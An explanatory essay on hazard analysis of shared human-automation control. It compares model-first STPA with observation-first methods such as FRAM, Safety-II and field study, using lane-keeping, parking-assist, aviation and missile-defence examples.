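# Model-first and observation-first hazard analysis of shared human-automation control

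## What shared control is and two ways to look for its hazards

In shared control, a person and an automated agent both influence the same process, at the same time or in turns. Airline pilots share control with autopilots, surgeons with robotic arms and drivers with steering assistants. Hazard analysis is the search for ways such an arrangement could hurt someone or destroy something, ideally before it does. An analyst can start from a description of how designers intend the control to work, or from a study of how people actually do the work.

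### A driver and a lane-keeping assistant

A lane-keeping assistant tracks the lane markings and acts when the car approaches them. *Applying Lane Keeping Support Test Track Performance to Real-Word Crash Data* (Wiacek, Forkenbrock and colleagues) describes its purpose as preventing the car from drifting out of its lane. In a haptic design, which works through touch, a motor applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so both steer at once. According to *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), the driver keeps the higher authority because he or she can always overrule the motor. The same paper cites evidence that this guidance lowers the risk of lane departure when drivers are tired or distracted, and that opposing torques can feel intrusive.

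BikeRadar's *Is lane-keeping car safety tech a danger to cyclists?* describes a hypothetical driver on a rural road who moves towards the middle to give a cyclist plenty of room. The lane-keeping assistant detects the white line and steers the car back towards the cyclist. A real crash in the US was somewhat similar. NHTSA (2024), the US road safety agency, investigated a crash in which a Kia driver felt what seemed to be steering assistance, steered sharply the other way and ended up in the opposing lane, in the path of a Subaru. Kia's representatives could not verify that the assistant had activated, because a mechanic hired by the owner had already inspected the car. The crash is therefore evidence of how a driver may react to a perceived push on the wheel, but much weaker evidence that the car pushed.

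In hazard analysis, a loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as the cyclist's death. A hazard is a system state that, together with unfavourable surroundings, leads to a loss. Here the hazard might be "the car is too close to another road user". The same swerve on an empty road would harm nobody. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) separate the two because engineers control only some of what produces a loss. In their nuclear plant example, engineers have some control over a release of radioactive material, which is the hazard, but none over the wind that carries it to a town.

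They add that a hazard must be a state nobody wants the system to enter. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though it can end in a loss, because preventing it would defeat the point of having aircraft. "The car is near the white line" is not a hazard either, since careful drivers go there on purpose. The assistant in BikeRadar's scene treats being near the line as a proxy for the hazard, which works well on a motorway with a dozing driver.

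The driver and the car are also part of a larger sociotechnical system, which consists of people, organisations and technology whose joint behaviour produces the result. Qureshi (2008) explains in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* that people and technology in such systems together deliver outcomes that neither could attain alone. For lane keeping, the system could include the engineers who set the torque, the authority that paints the lines and the garage that services the camera.

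Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise drawing the boundary around the parts that designers can influence. Abstraction means choosing what a description keeps, merges and leaves out. A diagram with a driver, an assistant, a car and a lane has everything an analyst needs to study drifting but leaves out the cyclist. If it also merges "the driver is drifting" and "the driver is moving over deliberately" into "the car approaches the line", it loses the distinction that matters in BikeRadar's scene.

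### Sharing, trading and supervising

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished sharing control, in which human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, in which they are active at different times. People still confuse the two. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, quote the distinction and give examples of each.

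The haptic steering wheel is an example of simultaneous control. So is a surgical arm for joint operations that the surgeon moves by hand and that resists only when the cutting tool starts to leave the planned region. Simultaneous control can also work without forces on the hands. In input mixing, a computer blends the driver's steering command with its own and sends the result to the wheels. The computer therefore determines the final command, and the driver cannot feel its contribution unless the designers add feedback. Without that feedback, the driver may first notice a disagreement from the path of the car, rather than from a force in the palms as with a haptic wheel.

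Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the vehicle ahead, is traded control. Abbink and colleagues recount a trial in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers had to disengage and re-engage the system whenever speed fell below 40 miles per hour, and had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. They preferred an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot, mainly because the constant switching annoyed them. Switching also matters for hazard analysis, because at each switch the driver's understanding of who is in control has to match the car's actual mode.

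Under supervisory control, the person sets goals and limits, the machine carries out the task using its own sensors, and the person monitors it. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, compares this to a human supervisor directing a subordinate, and notes that the machine need not be far away. For example, a surgeon using ROBODOC, an early robot for joint replacement, chose the implant and its position beforehand, then watched the robot mill the bone by itself and could abort. Supervision often involves trading control, because a supervisor who steps in takes control back. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, counts the move from direct control to supervision among the main changes in operators' work since the 1970s.

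Abbink and colleagues reserve the name "shared control" for the simultaneous kind, excluding trading and simple warning systems. This definition suits steering-wheel design better than hazard analysis, since a single car can pass through all three arrangements in one journey. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, uses the wider sense, from driver assistance up to highly automated vehicles. Monkhouse argues that automation undermines car makers' traditional reliance on the driver's control of the vehicle as a main defence against hazards.

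### Why nothing has to break

The danger in BikeRadar's scene comes from the combination of a camera that reads the line correctly, a motor that delivers the torque its designers specified and a driver who gives the cyclist room.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident of this type, involving a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway. Opening them in the air is dangerous, so the aircraft blocked them from opening until switches in the landing gear detected weight on the wheels. In this soft landing with a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The reversers stayed shut, as they were designed to do in flight, but the pilots expected them to open as usual. With little runway left, the pilots applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

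The pilots and the automatic protection on the Tupolev each acted on a mistaken process model. A process model is what a human controller believes about the state of the controlled system or, in software, the values of the variables that represent that state. The automatic protection treated the aircraft as airborne, and the pilots believed the reversers were open.

Leveson objects to labels like "pilot error", which could be applied here, because operators of automated systems often do the wrong thing when they are confused about the system's current state, and the label doesn't explain the confusion. She says software usually contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. "No failure" therefore means only that every component met its specification. The people who wrote the specification may still have made a mistake.

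Designers can sometimes remove a conflict once they know about it. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) used the torque from each agent and the car's sideways velocity to estimate how much the driver and the assistant were each contributing to the motion, and whether they were cooperating. Their controller used this estimate to switch the lane it followed when the driver wanted to change lanes, which made lane changes smoother and improved lane keeping. Before designers can make such a change, they have to realise that drivers push against the assistant for good reasons, and there is more than one way to find that out.

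### Two starting points

Model-first analysis starts from a description of how designers intend the system to be controlled, and works from losses down to their possible causes. The method discussed most below is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which searches a diagram of control loops for commands that would be unsafe in some context. Even before the car is finished, an analyst studying the lane-keeping assistant could start with the cyclist's death, identify passing too close as the hazard, and ask when a steering command could cause that hazard.

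Observation-first analysis builds its description of work from records or direct study of how the work is really done. The analyst might ride with drivers or go through crash reports and steering data to learn how people pass cyclists and whether they leave the assistant switched on. Analysts can organize this material with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which they describe work as linked functions and examine how the functions' ordinary variations combine.

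Two terms from ergonomics recur in the dispute between the two approaches. Work-as-imagined is work as designers and procedures describe it, while work-as-done is work as people carry it out. Suppose engineers assume that drivers will signal before deliberately crossing a line, but drivers tend not to when passing a cyclist on an empty road. The engineers' assumption is work-as-imagined, and the drivers' behavior is work-as-done.

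Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, points out that people also imagine their own work, where mistakes are easy to correct. Someone who plans a morning badly notices by lunchtime and adjusts. But a person who plans work for others, in another place and at another time, gets little such correction, and car designers are in that position with nearly every driver. Hollnagel adds that imagined work depends on an imagined world, the conditions that planners assume will hold. For a lane-keeping assistant, these might be clear markings and wide lanes.

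Model-first and observation-first analysis correspond only loosely to the study of imagined work and the study of real work. An analyst can draw a control diagram after months of watching operators, and Hollnagel's definition of work-as-done includes descriptions of how people do something, which somebody has to write and therefore abridge. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams present the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done as a way to compare expected and actual work without having to declare one of them correct, so a gap between the two does not by itself show that either is wrong.

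### Two meanings of "bottom-up"

Engineers call a method bottom-up when it reasons from parts to the whole. Their standard example is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences for the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a system that warns a driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. It calls FMEA bottom-up and STPA top-down.

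FMEA is "bottom-up" in the sense that it starts from a system's components. Someone trained in field studies will probably take the term to mean starting from the people who do the work and correcting management's view of it. Sulaman and colleagues followed steps that an analyst could complete without watching anybody drive. They divided the system into components according to its hardware and software architecture, assigned each component its function by interpreting the requirements, and then asked how it might fail. One of their examples is false activation of the brakes, caused by a defect in the software that determines brake pressure, with a possible crash between two cars as the effect. They also scored severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores into a priority number of at most 125.

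The direction of reasoning and the source of the system description are separate choices. Fault tree analysis works top-down, from an undesired event to its possible causes, and both it and FMEA normally rely on a design. FMEA therefore starts from the same kind of material as model-first analysis, though it does not reason down from losses. It would be a mistake to call FMEA observation-first because it is "bottom-up".

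### Where the traditions come from

The model-first tradition grew out of control engineering. In the 1940s, engineers began to describe the human operator of a tank or an aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for machines. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history covering 1940 to 1985, reports that such models eventually predicted an operator's responses with 95% accuracy in tasks like steering and tracking. They were of little help with less structured work such as medical diagnosis. System safety drew on the related ideas of system theory, which engineers first applied to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. STPA is based on system theory, which treats safety as a property of the interactions among components.

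The observation-first tradition has more scattered origins. During the Second World War, many cockpits, gun sights and radios did not fit the people who had to use them, and governments hired psychologists and physiologists to find out why. Human factors began as a discipline with this work, but much of the early research took place in laboratories, and field study came from elsewhere. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published a study of English coal miners that became a founding text on sociotechnical systems. Hollnagel traces the distinction between imagined and actual work to French ergonomics and a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge. In 1983 Hollnagel and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, the study of person and machine as a joint system in the setting where the work takes place.

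Control engineers had already arrived at something similar. In 1965 Duane McRuer and colleagues found that operators adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that the combined behaviour of person and machine stays roughly constant. They concluded that the combination should be modelled, rather than the person alone. Researchers therefore agreed fairly early that person and machine form one system, but they did not agree on where the description of that system should come from.

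## The case for starting from a model

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, would begin with control, meaning who can command what and what they can find out about the results. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), she describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens" and argues that this requires assumptions about how accidents happen. An analyst who assumes that accidents begin with broken parts will look for parts that could break, and may never consider a lane-keeping assistant that is working perfectly.

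### Accidents as inadequate control

Most older methods assume that a chain of events leads to an accident. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers can break the chain by choosing a metal that does not corrode or by putting a barrier around the tank. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) proposes a different model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats accidents as the result of a failure to enforce safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold for the system to stay safe.

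One of her examples is a chemical reactor in which water had to flow through a condenser whenever catalyst was flowing in. A computer controlled both valves. Nobody had told the software engineers that the water valve had to open first, and they apparently thought the order was irrelevant. An accident followed, although no component had failed.

The controllers that enforce the constraints form a hierarchy. Software controls a machine, an operator controls the software, managers control the operator's working conditions and regulators control the company. Each level sends commands or rules down and needs feedback from below. According to Leveson, any controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a process model. Many accidents begin in the process model. In several, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and saw an indication that it had moved, but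 the designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve.

Control can also decay when one part of a system is upgraded without the other. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The Air Force had given the jets newer, jam-resistant radios but had not upgraded the helicopters' radios. Each radio worked, but the new ones could not communicate with the old ones.

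Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents. It would be hard to refute, because they count interlocks, training, insurance, the courts and even self-interest as forms of control, and an investigator could therefore describe almost any accident as a failure of control. The better test of the model is whether it leads analysts to ask questions they would otherwise have missed.

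### The four steps on a lane-keeping assistant

STPA is a procedure based on the model. Applying Leveson and Thomas's rules to the haptic lane-keeping assistant gives something like the following, although a carmaker's analysis would be much longer.

**Losses and hazards.** Stakeholders first say which outcomes they will not accept. Two will do here:

- L-1: People inside or outside the car die or suffer injury.
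- L-2: The car, or something outside it, suffers damage.

The analysts then list the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses:

- H-1: The car violates the minimum separation from another road user or an object (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The car leaves the paved road (L-1, L-2).

"The camera misreads the line" cannot go on this list because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Listing it now would draw attention to camera faults and away from everything else that could put the car too close to a cyclist. "The car leaves its lane" also stays off the list because, like being near the white line, it is something drivers do on purpose.

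Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. For example, the car must keep the minimum separation from other road users and objects. A further constraint covers what must happen if it doesn't, such as detecting the violation and preventing a collision.

**Control structure.** The analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, their commands and the feedback they receive. Here the controllers are the driver and the assistant, and the process is the moving car. The driver turns the wheel and switches the assistant on or off. The assistant applies torque to the wheel. (Whether to draw the driver above the assistant or beside it is a decision with consequences of its own.)

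The analysts start from each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The assistant has to steer the car back when the driver lets it drift, so its process model needs a variable that distinguishes drifting from moving over deliberately. That variable needs a source, perhaps the indicator or the torque the driver is applying. If the only sensor is a camera pointed at the lines, the assistant cannot fulfil its responsibility, and the analysts can see this from the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram sometimes makes such flaws "painfully obvious". They also mention designs in which two controllers can send conflicting commands to one component with no way to detect the conflict.

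An **unsafe control action** is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because it is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong length of time. The analysts check every command in the diagram for all four possibilities. X and Y stand for times that engineers would set later.

| How the command is unsafe | The assistant's torque | The driver's steering |
|---|---|---|
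| Missing | The assistant does not push the car back while the car is drifting off the road and the driver is not steering (H-2). | The driver does not steer against the assistant while it is pushing the car towards a cyclist (H-1). |
| Given | The assistant pushes the car towards the edge of the road while the driver is moving out to pass a cyclist (H-1). | The driver steers sharply towards the middle of the road while another car is approaching in the opposing lane (H-1). |
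| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant starts to push more than X seconds after the car begins to cross the edge of the road, while the driver is not steering (H-2). | The driver starts to steer against the assistant more than Y seconds after it begins pushing the car towards a cyclist (H-1). |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant stops pushing before the car is parallel with the road, while the driver is not steering (H-2). | The driver keeps steering against the assistant after it has stopped pushing, while another car is approaching in the opposing lane (H-1). |

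Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. A push towards the edge of the road is the right command if the driver is dozing and the car is wandering into oncoming traffic. The context has to describe the real situation, not anyone's beliefs about it. "The assistant pushes because it has mistaken the manoeuvre for drifting" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the analysis deals with causes later.

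Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry for the push towards the cyclist, even if an engineer objected that the driver can always overpower the motor. STPA is a worst-case method, and the driver may overpower the motor too late. The entry becomes a requirement that the assistant not push the car towards the edge of the road while the driver is moving out to pass a cyclist.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts explain how each unsafe action could come about. For the push towards the cyclist, one scenario runs:

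> The driver moves out to pass a cyclist without signalling. The assistant pushes the car back because its process model has the value "drifting", which the software sets whenever the car nears a line with the indicator off. The engineers chose this rule because they assumed that drivers signal before they cross a line on purpose. The car passes the cyclist with less than the minimum separation (H-1).

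The scenario traces the push back to the process model, then to the feedback, and finally to an assumption about drivers. Designers can address each of these, for example by measuring the driver's torque as well as the indicator, much as Nishimura and colleagues did.

In a different scenario, the process model might be correct but the rule bad, so the software registers a deliberate movement and pushes anyway. In another, the assistant sends no command, but an electrical fault makes the motor turn. This involves no unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to look separately for hazards in which equipment carries out commands badly or acts without one. They warn against listing single factors such as "camera failure" instead of whole scenarios, because that reduces the analysis to an FMEA.

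### The driver as a controller

Leveson lists unsafe control actions in the same way for people and software but explains them differently. A person supervising automation needs a process model of the car and another of the assistant, and either can be wrong. People also revise their own rules, while the assistant follows the rules its designers gave it until somebody updates them. For example, a driver who has just picked up a rental car may try the brakes and steering before joining a motorway, and may drive the car quite differently a week later.

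Leveson conceded in 2011 that STPA could tell designers more about human controllers than it then did. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 thesis that Leveson supervised, France found that STPA encouraged analysts to consider how conditions lead to "errors" but gave them little help in understanding why people behave as they do. In France's extension, analysts ask how the operator chose what to do, what the operator believed about the system, and how the operator came to believe it.

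Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a joint project of General Motors and MIT, worked through an early version. Their unsafe control action was a driver who does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. They divided the driver's possible false beliefs into three groups:

- the state of the system: the driver thinks parking assist is on when it is off;
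- its behaviour: the driver thinks it will brake by itself;
- the environment: the driver has not seen the obstacle, or has seen it but does not realise that the car is heading for it.

They then asked where the driver's belief came from. Parking assist might have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver might have noticed a change but not understood it. In the second case, a louder warning tone would probably not help.

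The most useful case in the example may be the one in which the driver's beliefs are all correct. The driver knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that an obstacle is in the way, but still does not brake. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may be trying to switch the system off, or may be giving it more time to act. It would be wrong to label any of these "driver inattention".

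The same questions apply to the driver who does not steer against the lane-keeping assistant. The driver may believe that it is off or that it recognises cyclists. The driver may rightly be watching the cyclist, while the only sign that the assistant is active is a small lamp on the dashboard. Green and colleagues also distinguish a false belief from known ignorance. A driver who is unsure whether the assistant is on may check, but one who is sure that it is off has no reason to. In *Engineering for Humans*, a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. They wanted to understand why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it.

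Green and colleagues also counted the unsafe control actions in four designs with increasing automation:

| What the parking computer does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Steers, brakes, changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| All of these, and watches for obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

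Automation added ways for the computer to go wrong and removed hardly any of the ways the driver could. The counts show that the driver of the most automated car still needs about as much analysis as the driver of the least automated one. They don't show that the most automated design is the most dangerous, because they leave out how often each action would occur, and an analyst can raise a count by splitting one entry into two.

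Some researchers think that the extension still treats people too much like machines. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, studied a Dutch port where lorry drivers ignored signs diverting them from closed terminals. They found 92 unsafe control actions with ordinary STPA and used France's questions to help develop more than 400 loss scenarios. They then tried questions from a theory in which decisions emerge from a person's interaction with their surroundings rather than from rules in their head. This suggested that some drivers may head for a closed terminal just to see for themselves whether it is closed.

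That is a good idea, and it is missing from their scenarios for drivers who head to a closed terminal. But it would fit easily into STPA as a scenario in which a driver distrusts the sign and goes to look. Their result supports the claim that analysts need richer questions more than the claim that a control diagram cannot represent the answers.

### Before anything exists

The strongest practical argument for starting from a model is that analysts can do it early. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts need only one controller, one command and one controlled process to begin looking for unsafe control actions. They cite a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition by Frola and Miller, who claimed that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. The figure is too old to rely on for exact percentages, but the reasoning also applies to cars. While the lane-keeping assistant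 is still at the concept stage, a rule against pushing drivers towards cyclists adds one line to the specification. Once the carmaker has sold a hundred thousand cars with only a forward camera, the same rule might require another sensor in each.

Analysts who start early also don't need an accident to learn from. Leveson describes an STPA of an American missile defence system, where the hazard was an inadvertent launch. The fire control computer enabled firing when operators gave a "weapons free" command and the system had at least one active track, meaning a radar indication of a possible incoming missile. A track became inactive after a period without radar input, after the predicted time of impact or after a confirmed interception. Operators could turn off any of these criteria, and the designers had not considered what would happen if someone turned off all three. Old tracks would then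 stay active indefinitely, and an accidental "weapons free" command would enable firing immediately, even with no missile approaching. No component would have failed, and observers could have watched the crews for years without seeing anyone choose that combination.

Other examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Leveson and Thomas's analysis of an aircraft's automatic brakes includes scenarios in which the wheels skim over a wet runway or signals conflict during a crosswind landing. Earlier in their handbook, they describe real accidents with both causes, including the Tupolev accident in Moscow. The example therefore shows that analysts can record such causes in STPA, but not that they would have thought of them beforehand. The lane-keeping table has the same weakness, since its cyclist case comes from BikeRadar and its driver who steers too hard into the opposing lane resembles the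 one in NHTSA's Kia investigation.

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that STPA relies on analysts' ability to identify most hazardous scenarios during design, and argues that the growing complexity of distributed sociotechnical systems exposes this as a fundamental limitation. The missile case shows that analysts can identify some scenarios that nobody had thought of, but not what share they found, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed.

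Traceability is a smaller but more secure advantage. The rule about cyclists traces back to an unsafe control action, then to H-1, then to a person's death. If someone later proposes deleting the rule to save money, the reason for it is on record. The links also help check the list of hazards, since an unsafe control action that leads to no listed hazard suggests that one is missing. They don't show whether the requirements are complete, because every requirement can trace back to a loss even if some route to the same loss has no requirement.

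### How complete the search is

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it gives one, the command may be wrong for the situation, including wrong in strength or direction. Or it may be right but come at the wrong time, or start at the right time and last too long or not long enough. Because these types cover every case, analysts have a stopping point that brainstorming lacks. They can stop once they have checked every command in the diagram against all four types.

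Analysts can be just as systematic about contexts. Leveson mentions a procedure by Thomas for considering every combination of the relevant variables. Suppose the analysts of the lane-keeping assistant choose three yes-or-no variables: whether the car is near a line, whether the driver is steering deliberately, and whether a road user is where the push would send the car. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The analysts then consider what happens in each context if the assistant pushes and if it doesn't, which gives 16 cases, including BikeRadar's scene.

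Now suppose that the analysts were thinking about tired drivers on motorways and chose only the first variable. There are two contexts and four cases:

| | The assistant pushes | The assistant does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Car near a line | Safe | Hazard: the car may leave the road |
| Car not near a line | Hazard: the push may itself send the car off course | Safe |

The analysts have followed the procedure and filled the table, but the cyclist's death is in the top left-hand cell, under "safe". The table is complete only for the commands and variables they chose, and they cannot tell from a full table whether they left one out.

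Loss scenarios lack even this relative completeness. An analyst can check that the scenarios cover the controller, the process model, the feedback and the equipment, but cannot list every reason why a driver might hold a false belief. Leveson and Thomas end several of their lists of causes with "etc." Leveson calls finding scenarios the usual "magic" step of hazard analysis, and claims only that STPA gives more guidance for it and covers more than failures. Leveson and Thomas also point out that the diagram does not normally show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread.

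Defenders can answer that the steps correct one another. An analyst who draws a command as feedback by mistake will miss it when searching for unsafe commands, but should find the same scenarios when later searching for missing or delayed feedback. This is a strength when the analyst puts something in the wrong place in the model, but it doesn't help when the analyst leaves something out, such as a cyclist.

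The guarantee is still useful because it prevents a team from considering what happens when the assistant pushes at the wrong moment but forgetting to ask what happens when it stops too soon. *An STPA Primer* makes the much stronger claim that the causes found with STPA are a superset of those found with other techniques. An argument about four categories cannot establish this, because it depends on what real analysts find, which has to be tested in comparative trials.

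### Whose work is in the diagram

An observation-first critic who called a control structure a diagram of work-as-imagined would be partly misreading it. An arrow from the driver to the assistant means that the driver can send a command. Leveson and Thomas insist that it does not mean anyone will obey, and they add that people sometimes have good reasons to disregard a command. Leveson also writes that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, and that their departures usually look rational once investigators understand the workload and time pressure. She describes the designer's model as an idealisation formed before the system exists, while operators keep testing their own models against the real system.

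The more serious version of the objection is about where analysts get their information. Leveson and Thomas count users and operators among the stakeholders who say which losses matter. They also describe an analysis that included people who knew the work, at an aircraft factory that was introducing robots and powered vehicles that workers steered with a handheld control. An eight-member team from integration, engineering, operations and maintenance spent about 300 hours on the analysis over three weeks, much of it in one-to-one meetings.

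The vehicles relied on scanners to avoid hitting people. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed scanners that malfunctioned and put them behind schedule. The STPA team took this work-as-done into account. They realised that the next person to drive the vehicle would not know that the scanners were off, and discussed a warning light or tone for everyone nearby.

At the Dutch port, Phillips and colleagues worked from documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of port management. They answered the questions about what the lorry drivers believed from their own understanding of the drivers' situation, and postponed interviews with the people who decide and act in the system. Both teams used STPA, which can include operators' knowledge, but whether an analysis does so depends on whom the analysts talk to.

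The other reply is that the analysis should continue after the system enters service. Leveson wants designers to write down their assumptions so that others can audit them during operation, and analysts to return to the model before every planned change and after every accident or incident. For the lane-keeping assistant, the carmaker could count how often drivers overpower the motor without signalling. If they do it whenever they pass a cyclist, the carmaker could learn before anyone gets hurt that the assumption about indicators is wrong.

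Organisations do not always keep their hazard analyses up to date. Engineers identified during the Space Shuttle's design that foam could damage the thermal surfaces. Over the years, Leveson reports, the programme dropped its process for updating the hazard analysis after in-flight anomalies, and NASA's standard required a new review only for a new or changed design. Foam then damaged *Columbia*, and the crew died.

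Audits also need a written assumption to check. It is easy to check whether drivers signal before crossing a line, but an engineer who has never thought about passing a cyclist has no reason to write that assumption down. The engineer will probably learn about it from a complaint, a crash or a ride as a passenger.

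## The case for starting from observed work

An engineer riding as a passenger might see the driver steer around a cyclist without signalling, overpowering the lane-keeping assistant until the car has passed. The driver would probably not mention it afterwards, because it took two seconds and it worked. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and like-minded field researchers think that safety depends largely on small corrections like this one. Designers rarely write them down, so an analyst who starts from the design documents is unlikely to find them.

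### How adjustments keep work safe

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, apply the argument to hospitals. A guideline on a common complaint such as headache or asthma may fill fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. Staff cope by adjusting their work to the time, equipment and colleagues they have.

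The adjustments are approximate and usually work, but occasionally several combine badly and a patient is harmed. On this view, the same adjustments lead to both accidents and successful work, so managers who eliminate them to prevent accidents also lose what makes ordinary days go well. Hollnagel and his co-authors criticise an approach they call Safety-I, in which analysts look for what goes wrong and try to eliminate the cause. They propose Safety-II, in which analysts study how work usually succeeds and try to make it succeed as often as possible.

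Field researchers had reached part of this conclusion earlier, though safety was not their main concern. In the 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had programmed in a plan of what users would do, but the system could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. While the users discussed their confusion aloud, the machine kept displaying instructions for a step they had not reached. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource while they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. A lane-keeping assistant that infers "drifting" from a nearby line and an inactive indicator has a similar problem, because it too detects little of what the user is doing.

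Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship. When the ship lost power on its way into harbour and its gyrocompass failed, the sailors had to correct each compass bearing by hand. After some confused attempts, they settled into a way of dividing the arithmetic that worked, though none of them had planned it.

Haavik (2021) reports in *Debates and politics in safety science* that sociologists and anthropologists entered the field in growing numbers from the 1980s, and counts the resilience engineering of Hollnagel, Woods and others among its most recent schools. Woods's work is especially relevant to shared control. He and Nadine Sarter studied automation surprises among airline pilots, in which automation behaves differently from what its operator expects. He also uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's capacity to stretch when a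 surprise takes it beyond what it can normally handle. On a flight deck, that capacity often comes from a pilot who notices that the autopilot is in the wrong mode and takes over.

Hollnagel and his co-authors concede that the need for adjustment will be small in "tractable and well-engineered systems", and give aviation and mining as examples. If that is right, their argument is weakest in some of the industries with the most automation. But they also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Automation may therefore make adjustments rarer but harder. A driver with a lane-keeping assistant, for example, has less to correct on a motorway but must still handle more difficult situations, such as encountering a cyclist.

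### Ways of watching

Ethnographers spend weeks or months among the people they study. They note what people do, say and keep within reach, and ask about it as it happens. This is the best way to find something nobody thought to ask about, such as a strip of tape over a sensor. But one researcher can follow only a few people, so it is hard to learn how common the tape is. The researcher will also probably not see a rare emergency during the visit.

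Interviews about critical incidents can cover those emergencies. The interviewer asks someone to recount a real event from start to finish, then goes back through it and asks what the person noticed, expected and considered doing at each point. The answers can reveal the person's process model, which an observer cannot see. But they depend on memory, and people who know how an event ended tend to recall the warning signs as clearer than they were. Corrections that people make without thinking, like leaning on a steering wheel, may never come up.

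In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary scheduled flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. Airlines already tested their pilots on check flights, but pilots know they are being graded on those flights and can adjust their behavior. In an audit, the crew can refuse the observer, the notes carry no names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what is in them.

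The observer writes an account of the flight and classifies what happened. A threat is a difficulty that the crew did not create but must handle, such as a storm or a late change of runway. An error is a deviation by the crew from what they or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a result such as flying too fast on the approach or turning onto the wrong taxiway. The observer also records whether the crew noticed each one and how they responded. Suppose one pilot enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot and the other catches it ten seconds later. No accident database would include this event, but an airline with notes from many flights can learn which mistakes its crews usually catch and which go unnoticed.

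The observer can see that the altitude is wrong but not why the pilot thought it was right. Observers identify many errors by comparing the crew's actions with the airline's procedures, so an audit of work-as-done still relies partly on work-as-imagined.

Logs and video cover far more work than any observer could. A carmaker could log the torque from the driver and from the assistant on every journey, as researchers have used radar records to study how pilots respond to collision warnings. The cyclist would not appear in the log but would appear in video from a forward-facing camera. Neither recording would show whether the driver thought the assistant was on. Recordings are also limited to what somebody chose to record, and an engineer who never thought of cyclists may have left out the camera.

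### What observers change and what they select

People often follow procedures more closely when somebody is taking notes. The guarantees in a cockpit audit reduce the incentive to perform for the observer, but the crew still know the observer is there. An ethnographer who stays for months can hope that people get used to being observed. Logs avoid most of this problem, at least until drivers or nurses learn that their employer reads them.

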